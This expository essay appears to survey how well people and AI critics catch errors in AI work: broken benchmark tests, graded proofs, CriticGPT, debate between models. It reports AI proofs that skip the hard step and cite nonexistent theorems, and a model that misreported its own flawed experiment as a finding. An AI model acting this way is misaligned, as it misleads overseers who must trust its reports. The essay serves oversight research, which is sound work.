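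The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The developers of a program called flipt had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved the same as "is one of", and their tests checked for this behavior. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the old tests stayed in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a simpler example, in which the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test requires two.

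The faults people find depend partly on where they look. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model kept failing, so it mostly found tests that were too strict. When a lenient test passes incorrect solutions, nobody has a reason to investigate. Similarly, if developers recheck only those of human supervisors' rejections that look surprising, they will find false rejects but leave the false accepts in the training data.

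### Proofs graded twice

A written proof can't be run like a program, so someone has to read it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that AI models wrote for competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The project took four weeks, so each judge would have had to average about 15 proofs a day, even without days off.

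The judges saw an official solution when one was available and could decline to grade a proof they didn't feel qualified to judge. For most of the project, they also had an AI-written summary of possible problems. About 43% of the proofs were correct.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

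(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. This is the researchers' own estimate of how often a judge was wrong.

The 5% estimate combines false accepts with false rejects. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If all of them did, each judge accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs and never rejected a correct one. That is much less reassuring than 5%, and most of the proofs had only one judge.

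The estimate also depends on the judges' mistakes being unrelated. If one proof in ten contained an error so well hidden that every judge missed it, the same 90.4% agreement would mean that judges were wrong about 15% of the time.

Comparing final answers is easier than reading proofs, but it misses a lot of bad reasoning. For contests with short answers, judges read only the solutions that reached the right answer. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two models scored similarly on final answers.

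### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the fault

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, tested models on problems from mathematical research. The mathematician who wrote each problem normally grades the answers. To see how much depends on the grader, the researchers had several people grade answers to 18 of the problems and made 144 comparisons between pairs of grades. The table shows how often two graders agreed, leaving out cases where either one was unsure or thought the question didn't apply:

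| Question about the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Does it invent facts or references? | 74.4% |
| Does it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Is its logic faulty? | 66.7% |

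The graders had a sample solution next to the model's answer, so they could often judge the end result by comparing the two, but to judge the logic they had to follow the argument. The 66.7% agreement rate is also less impressive than it looks, because graders sometimes agree by chance. If each grader reported faulty logic in a random 40% of answers, two graders would still agree 52% of the time.

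Some of the disagreement may be about how to label an error, since a bad step can be both a logical error and a misunderstood concept. Graders also gave each answer an overall mark from 0 to 3. They chose the same mark 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

Some disagreements were clearly errors. Schmitt and colleagues found that the second person to grade a solution sometimes wrongly rejected it because they didn't know that a result it cited exists and applies. The problem's author would be less likely to make this mistake. These graders were also mathematicians, so even a modest gap in specialized knowledge can change the verdict.

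*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how well people can locate a mistake. It used 600 AI-written solutions to university-level textbook problems, with each solution divided into numbered steps. The graders had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications and could see a reference solution. Two people graded 180 of the solutions without seeing each other's work.

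Two people checking the same solution agreed on 89.4% of verdicts, almost the same rate as the Olympiad judges. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step in only 52.8% of cases and were within one step in 76.9%. If two people never misplaced the error at the same step, each would have located it correctly about 73% of the time, because 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53.

Many of the near misses may not be serious errors. Suppose step 6 assumes without saying so that a function is continuous, and step 7 uses a theorem that requires continuity. One grader may blame step 6 and the other step 7, even though they understand the flaw in the same way. The choice still affects a process reward model, which is trained to treat the blamed step as wrong and every earlier step as right.

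Fang and colleagues collected these verdicts to test an AI grader that reviews each solution eight times and rejects it if any review reports a substantive error. People accepted 91.3% of the solutions when no review reported an error, 68.4% when exactly one did, and 2.8% when all eight did. An error reported by only one review was therefore usually a false alarm. I calculate from the reported rates that the grader accepted about 7% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 22% of the right ones.

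OpenAI also let a single objection decide the outcome in its first screening of SWE-bench. Discarding every lone objection would instead lose the ones that are right, which were roughly 30% in Fang and colleagues' study. It is safer to have a second person check each one.

### Research proofs that hide the hard part

The First Proof project tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, gave anyone a week to try ten problems. On the day the organizers released the answers, OpenAI's chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six of their ten solutions were very likely correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that mathematicians soon pointed to potential holes in at least one of the six.

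Experts were also starting to question several other solutions that had looked credible at first. The organizers' own trials had produced confidently worded proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. People formed their early impressions of the submissions before anyone had examined them thoroughly, so those impressions don't give an error rate. But they show that even people with access to a lot of mathematical expertise can be too optimistic after a few days.

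For the second round, the organizers recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three of them assessed each of 39 solutions from four AI systems, without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The referees met for two days, and each had up to four solutions to read, of at most 12 pages. The editors rated five solutions as essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and three as needing major revisions, and rejected the other 19.

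The wrong solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. A supervisor who can follow only the routine steps of such a proof will find nothing wrong with it. Random checks may also miss the gap because they are poor at catching a single fault.

False citations make the missing step even harder to notice. One solution to a geometry problem quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed. A solution to another problem cited a real result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows certain exceptions. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

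Comparing several models' answers may not help people judge them correctly. Schmitt and colleagues found that models often make a problem much easier by relying on a single false assumption, sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, and a reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Different standards

Mathematicians can disagree about a proof even when none of them has missed a mistake. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a short argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after seeing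 an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

Showing people the objection is a good way to tell whether they made an error or apply a different standard, because someone who overlooked a mistake will usually change their verdict, while someone who thinks the gap is too small to matter will not.

The First Proof referees had the second kind of disagreement over one solution about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independent vectors. They all saw a major gap in the solution, which cited the literature for a fact that wasn't there. They thought the fact was probably true and would take substantial work to prove. They still debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

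Clearer instructions can resolve disagreements about standards. When referees asked where to draw the line between minor and major revisions, the organizers told them to call an error minor only if they would trust a specialist's fix without checking it. Instructions help less when a judge overlooks an error. Dekoninck and colleagues improved their guidelines throughout the project, but most of the remaining disagreements came from mistakes that a judge had missed.

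### What this means for each signal

These results favor asking people who flag errors for both a verdict and a location, but trusting the location less. The graders in Fang and colleagues' study agreed well on which solutions were wrong, so the verdict is a fairly consistent signal. The location is still worth collecting because a second person can check it quickly. Developers could also treat the steps next to a flagged one as uncertain, rather than penalizing one exact step.

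There is less evidence about pairwise preferences, because most of these studies asked people to judge one piece of work at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues tested pairwise comparison with an AI judge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and then tried to pick the best one. A single proof was correct about 26% of the time. When the model judged each proof separately and picked one that did well, its choice was correct about 36% of the time. When it compared the proofs in pairs, its choice was correct 47% of the time.

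Comparisons may therefore reveal differences that separate judgments miss. However, more than half of the winning proofs were still wrong, and the comparisons don't show which ones. It is also unclear whether people would benefit as much, particularly if they can't follow either proof.

Demonstrations were less reliable in these studies than one might expect. Reference solutions and tests are demonstrations that someone has already checked and used, often as the standard for judging other solutions. A mistake in one of them is a systematic error, because it affects every solution in the same way. If a model attempts the flipt task 1,000 times, the tests will reject every attempt that implements the operator correctly.

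Even a correct reference solution is of limited use for finding mistakes in a different proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight AI judges the official solutions, the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. A reference proof shows one way to solve the problem, so if a model took another route, the judge still has to find the bad step unaided.

### What machine-checked proof leaves to people

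A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for a person to check each step of a proof. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. If the proof skips a step, the check fails. Users still have to make sure that the proof doesn't add its own assumptions or leave a placeholder for an argument, but software can report both.

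Formal proof checking would catch the worst faults in the First Proof solutions. A formal proof can't cite a theorem that doesn't exist, because the kernel must check a proof of every theorem cited. It also can't use a theorem that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, because those are different statements. If the kernel works correctly, a person can rely on the result however long the proof is, even if they can't follow a single line of it.

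Formal proofs have been harder for models to produce than proofs in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues examined a set of university competition problems in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of them in ordinary language, while the best openly available formal system they considered solved less than 19%. These figures are now old, and a formal system with more elaborate tools had already reached 50% that year.

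The kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that this statement says what they meant. Lean accepts the following, for example:

```lean
example : ∃ a b : ℕ, a - b = 0 ∧ a ≠ b :=
  ⟨3, 5, by decide⟩
```

One theorem in Lean states that there are two different natural numbers whose difference is zero, with 3 and 5 as an example. This is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The proof is correct, but someone who doesn't know this convention will misunderstand what it proves.

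The same problem arises with programs. Suppose we want to prove that the file function is secure, and we state that every file it opens has its true location inside "/safedir". A function that refuses every path satisfies this statement, so we also have to require that the function opens every permitted file.

Even then, the statement depends on a description of how files behave. The `realpath` version of the function fixes both of ChatGPT's mistakes, but it checks the path before opening the file. An attacker who can replace the file with a link after the check and before the opening can still make the function open something outside the directory. A proof that assumes files never change would show that the function is secure. Someone would have to ask whether that assumption holds on a real computer to notice the problem.

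Some requirements are difficult to state formally. Schmitt and colleagues describe a problem that required a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, which roughly means an expression without a long sum. The Grok-4 model's answer still contained a sum, and the grader gave it two points out of three. A proof assistant could confirm that the expression gives the right number in every case, but not that it is the sort of formula the problem's author wanted.

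Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but it can require the same specialized knowledge. In the second round of First Proof, one problem asked about a newly defined geometric object. The problem's author thought the main difficulty was understanding the definition, after which the object's properties were fairly easy to work out. Even with a machine-checked proof, people would still have to understand such a definition to check the statement, and that is most of the difficulty in a problem like this one.

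## AI-written critiques as help for human judges

AI-written critiques help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss in summaries and short programs. But critiques made no clear difference when contractors judged solutions to very hard programming problems. Experiments with AI judges suggest that a critique helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of believing or ignoring them.

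### From searching to checking

Someone reviewing ChatGPT's file function without help has to think of a path that breaks it, out of endless possibilities. A critique such as "this also accepts /safedir_other" gives the reviewer a specific path to test. The reviewer can then confirm the flaw by running the function on a file in that directory and seeing it open. If the critique mentions symbolic links, a reviewer who has never heard of them can at least look up the term.

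An AI-written critique only helps a human judge if its claims are easier to check than the answer. An AI might object that a plan to stop climate change would cause a recession, and judging that could be as hard as judging the plan.

A critique that reports no flaws is weaker evidence than one that reports a real flaw. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and a critic reports a real flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and never invents any. If the critic finds nothing, the answer still has a one in six chance of being wrong. A judge can't work out that probability without knowing how often the critic misses flaws, which is hard to measure for flaws that people miss too.

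### Summaries with and without critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries and critiques. Labelers then listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of texts they hadn't seen. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

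Labelers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers also reported a larger number of serious flaws and of inaccuracies. Labelers with critiques found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

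People may accept a complaint because it sounds plausible, so more objections don't necessarily mean better judgment. To test this, the researchers had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice, then check whether other labelers had found it. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques.

The writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws reported without help and 71% of those reported with it, so critiques hardly changed accuracy. But people reported more flaws with help, both real and false. From the published averages, I calculate that real flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and false ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

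This is good evidence that critiques make people more thorough. It is weaker evidence that critiques help with tasks beyond people's skill, because the labelers understood the task well and needed only about ten minutes for each summary. The model had also learned to write critiques from the same group of labelers. It could point out a flaw to one labeler that another would have noticed, but the experiment doesn't show that it could find flaws that all of them would miss.

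### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't describe

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by comparing how well models generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them.

Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same story. The quality of one chosen at random shows how well the model generates. To measure discrimination, the researchers chose the summary that the model considered less likely to have a flaw. To measure critiquing, they had the model criticize both summaries, had people judge how valid and serious the criticisms were, and chose the summary with the less serious flaw. They then compared the quality of the chosen summaries.

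Discrimination and critiquing both beat random choice unless the model couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, discrimination worked better than critiquing, by about the same margin for small and large models. Discrimination also worked better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiquing worked better on addition and a reading test.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interprets the result for summaries as a sign that models know about some problems that they can't or don't put into words. This would seriously limit critiques, because a judge can't check a claim that the critic never makes. The paper acknowledges that a model might instead recognize a writing style that often goes with flawed summaries, in which case it has no particular flaw to describe.

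McAleese and colleagues later found that critiques can reveal bugs that discrimination misses. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticize, but that the models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging because critics have to improve to keep up with better models. The researchers had no strong reason to think the trend would always hold, and they hadn't trained the models with reinforcement learning.

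### Planting bugs to train a critic

People can train a critic by saying which of several critiques is best, as they would with any other output. But to do this well, they have to know whether the claimed mistakes are real and whether the critique missed any. McAleese and colleagues found a clever way around part of this problem when they trained CriticGPT:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug. In one example, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which makes *n* separate lists, becomes `[[]] * n`, which makes *n* references to the same list. Adding an item to one list then seems to add it to all of them.
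2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code several times. If the critic finds the bug too easily, they plant a harder one. The aim is a bug that the critic misses at least one time in three.
4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the code, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses any serious problem, complains about trivial things or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
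5. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score well.

The contractor knows where the bug is because they put it there. They might miss the same bug in someone else's code, but they can reliably tell whether a critique mentions it. The label therefore doesn't depend on their skill at finding mistakes, which is a great advantage when training a critic to notice more than people do.

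The results suggest that this matters in practice. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests.

However, contractors can plant only the kinds of bug they understand. Someone who has never heard of symbolic links won't write a security hole that uses them. Contractors also know only about the bug they planted, so they must judge for themselves whether a critic's other claims are true.

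Planted bugs also differ from the ones models make. Before the researchers added a search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The search step compares 28 sampled critiques for each piece of code and chooses the one with the highest total of reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticizes. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more trivial complaints and invented problems.

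### How CriticGPT compared with people

The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT when simply asked for a critique. On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

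The researchers think people did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then because the bugs were difficult. Part of the gap may therefore come from effort rather than skill, and the researchers believe that some people could do better than the models.

The team also tested critiques of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. The best-known result is that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but there are two versions of this claim. The paper's abstract compares the critiques with those written by people, whereas OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compares them with those written by ChatGPT. An appendix to the paper shows that both versions are right, because the two comparisons happened to give almost the same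 number:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person working alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person working alone | 60.4% |

In the third comparison, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and added their own less often. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those by people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, they had fewer invented problems but weren't more comprehensive.

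The person therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's claims. This suits a supervisor with limited skill, who only has to check those claims, but the person will usually miss any bug that CriticGPT misses.

### Rechecking answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, unlike the tasks CriticGPT had trained on. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless.

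The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so critiques didn't necessarily make reviewers four times as good at finding false accepts. If CriticGPT reported a problem in half of the answers, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 12% of all answers. Some reviewers may also have believed false claims in the critiques.

The result is still useful because a critic can go through all the work supervisors have approved and pick out the answers that most need a second look.

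### A harder test with a disappointing result

An appendix to the CriticGPT paper describes an experiment closer to the situation of a supervisor who can't do the task. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run any code. They picked correctly less often on harder problems, and AI critiques of both solutions made no significant difference.

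The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had to generate many solutions to get one that passed, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search step. Today's models are much stronger, so the result doesn't rule out that critiques can help with hard problems.

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured how many bugs a critique mentioned or which critique people preferred. One experiment measured whether people chose the right answer, and there the critiques didn't clearly help. This result weakens the case, based on the other experiments, that critiques help human judges.

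The experiment also had people give a pairwise preference instead of a list of mistakes. Saunders and colleagues first had people compare summaries with the help of critiques, but found this harder to work with and switched to having them list flaws. The evidence that critiques help people flag errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that critiques improve their preferences.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

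Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with AI models as judges. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debates, a critic says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge didn't see the tests or answer keys that showed which solutions were correct.

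The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing correct solutions and another for recognizing wrong ones. Each score is low if the judge misses many solutions of that kind or wrongly labels others as that kind. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

The table shows how debate changed macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict, based on a review of the transcripts:

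| Debaters and judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
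| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. False accepts fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in all three, while false rejects stayed about the same. Reducing false accepts matters more for training, because they reward wrong answers.

Two of the judges that benefited could solve only 13% and 29% of the problems themselves. This is hopeful for supervisors who can't do a task. A critic can point to an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, or to an input that breaks a program, and the judge can check this without knowing the right answer.

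Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps under two conditions: it must classify solutions as right or wrong better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check its claims. In the last two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, or none. The judges also checked much less when there was a critic, and tended to summarize its argument as if it were testimony.

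Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could recognize wrong answers that the judge would have approved. The stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate didn't help, so it wasn't enough for judging to be easier than solving.

The critic's accuracy also seems to limit the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's argument had almost exactly the same macro-F1 as the critic. These critics usually erred by approving bad solutions, so the judges probably approved many of the same ones.

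Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides replied to each other, changed few verdicts and had no measurable effect on macro-F1. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for its own solution helped less than a critic did, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. For judging a single answer, one independent critique may be a good substitute for a full debate while using much less computation.

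Five pairings aren't enough to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough, or which matters more. A person might also react to a critic differently than a small language model would.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic can correctly reject a solution but blame the wrong step. A careful judge who checks the critique and finds it false may then approve the flawed solution.

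Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, measured these abilities separately. They collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors. Models had to say whether each solution was flawed and identify the error. Another model then judged whether they had named the same error as the expert. These are the best models' results on some of the tasks:

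| Task | Score for the verdict (F1) | Flaws correctly identified | Experts who did the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | no human comparison |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasons | not measured | 40% | 26% |

The first two columns use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But some models that did about equally well on verdicts differed considerably in how often they identified the error. For example, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed answers to the science questions, but worse at explaining what was wrong with them. A developer who chooses a critic by the accuracy of its verdicts could therefore choose one whose explanations mislead people.

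The last row shows the hardest task, in which the argument correctly says whether a program works but gives a bad reason. Experts did even worse than the best model, and disagreed so often that some cases may have had no clear answer. A judge faces a similar task when deciding whether a critique is right for the right reason.

The human figures on the medical questions come from only one clinician, whereas several clinicians had helped to establish which errors were real. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

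### Invented mistakes

In an example from the CriticGPT paper, the model reviews a person's encryption function and makes at least one false claim about it. Someone who doesn't know much about encryption would have trouble telling the false claim from a real problem. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes give wrong labels after reading about an invented bug.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A critic reports a real flaw in 70 of the 100 wrong answers and an invented flaw in 90 of the right ones. The table compares a judge who believes every claim with one who checks them, confirming 90% of the real flaws and recognizing 80% of the invented ones. Both judges approve every answer in which the critic reports no flaw.

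| | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge believes every claim | 30 | 90 |
| Judge checks every claim | 37 | 18 |

Checking prevents 72 false rejects and adds only 7 false accepts. But a judge who can't tell real flaws from invented ones would do no better than chance, and might do better by following the critic. A supervisor's skill at checking claims is therefore worth testing before developers rely on it, for instance with answers that contain known flaws.

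### Mistakes without a single location

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer. This works well for `[[]] * n`, where the whole mistake is in one expression. It works less well when each line is fine by itself and the mistake is in how the lines combine. For example, the `realpath` version of the file function checks a path and then opens the file, and an attacker can swap the file in between.

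McAleese and colleagues tested their critic on fairly short pieces of code. It didn't have to deal with several files at once, and they didn't study bugs spread across many lines. In a large program, one file might treat a value as meters while another provides it in feet. To confirm a critique that points out this mismatch, a judge would have to read both files, and perhaps all the code that connects them.

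Missing steps cause a similar problem because a critique has nothing to quote. It can still report what is missing, as most of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected did, but their labelers could compare each summary with the original text. A judge reading a research proof has no such text and may not know that the proof needed another step.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Using the same model as author and critic makes sense because the critic should then have all the author's knowledge, including knowledge of any flaws in the author's work. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs for this reason. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same trained model.

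Having a model critique its own work helps when it has overlooked a problem or learned to hide one, but not when it has learned something false. If a model has wrongly learned that `commonpath` follows symbolic links, it may write an insecure function and then approve it as a critic. More critiques by the same model are unlikely to help.

Models may also be biased toward their own work. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias in AI judges. A critic with the same bias could steer a judge away from the better answer when one of the options is the critic's own.

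A model can also misunderstand its own mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but didn't give them enough room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. If GPT-6 Astra had critiqued the report, it might well have made the same mistake again.

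A critic model from another developer could help, though models trained on similar text may still share mistakes. Developers can test for this by measuring how often the critic catches errors the author model actually made. Results on planted bugs are weak evidence of whether the critic catches errors that both models make.

### Judges who defer

People can also trust a critique too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread is what we'd expect if the critique anchored their judgment, but four people are too few for a firm conclusion.

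Closer agreement among judges may just mean that they are all repeating the same critique. The nine independent judges in the earlier example were each right 70% of the time, but their majority was right about 90% of the time. If all nine followed one critic that is right 80% of the time, each judge would become more accurate, but the majority's accuracy would fall to 80% because the critic's systematic errors would replace the judges' random ones.

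Attitudes toward AI seem to affect how much people defer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer wrong labels in place. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half of the annotators didn't answer the survey about their attitudes, so the link between attitudes and accuracy may not hold for everyone.

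*Confirmation bias* emphasizes that it's particularly hard to help people who have already seen the output of an AI system that is usually right. Asking judges to record their own verdict before they see the critique might help, and would also show how often the critique changes their minds. Developers could also plant false claims in a few critiques to find out which judges approve them.

In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice and AI assistance stopped making a difference. This is good if they learned to do the task, but a benefit measured with beginners may not last.

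### Do better labels train a better model?

Helping supervisors is meant to produce better models, but CriticGPT's developers didn't test whether it does. McAleese and colleagues explain that the ideal experiment would train one model on labels from people with critiques and another on labels from people without them, then compare the code the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

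Later studies have tested related ideas:

- In *Critique-RL* (2025), trained critics helped another model improve its answers to mathematics problems. Even the simplest trained critic raised accuracy on MATH by six to seven points. But the critic helped the model revise its answers, and didn't help anyone label them.
- *CriticSearch* (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching, and had a critic reward individual steps. Models trained with a larger critic did better on average than those with a smaller critic or none. The larger critic also agreed more with human annotators, but no person used its critiques to make a judgment.
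- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded reward models for making the same main arguments as human critiques. They did better than reward models trained only on which answer people preferred.
- *EnGRICH* (2026) used 60,000 preferences and added human critiques to as many as 12,000 of them. The reward models improved as the number of critiques increased, and the researchers then used such reward models to train language models.

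These studies and the experiments by Ye and Benton on written feedback make it plausible that good critiques improve training. But none of them compared models trained on labels that people gave with and without the help of AI critiques. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on their judges' verdicts either.

The missing experiment matters because fewer labeling errors don't always make a better training signal. Suppose that supervisors working alone randomly miss 40% of flaws of every kind. Flawed answers are then rewarded 40% of the time and sound ones nearly always, so training still favors sound answers. With critiques, the same supervisors might miss only 10% of flaws overall, but miss every flaw involving symbolic links because the critic never mentions them. Answers with that flaw would be rewarded as often as sound ones, so training would not discourage it.

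## Learning from weak labels and from easier tasks

A strong model can learn to do a task better than the supervisor who labels its training data, provided it already has most of the skill and can't easily predict the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor can also label only easier tasks, where their labels are right. Both approaches have done well in experiments with known answers, but both rely on the model generalizing from the labels as people intended, and the experiments differ widely in how often it does.

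### Measuring the recovered gap

As a formula, performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here the student has trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. An image experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a worked example. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of test images right. A newer vision model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so

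PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes useless when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and got a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling model beat the supervisor by less than a tenth of a point.

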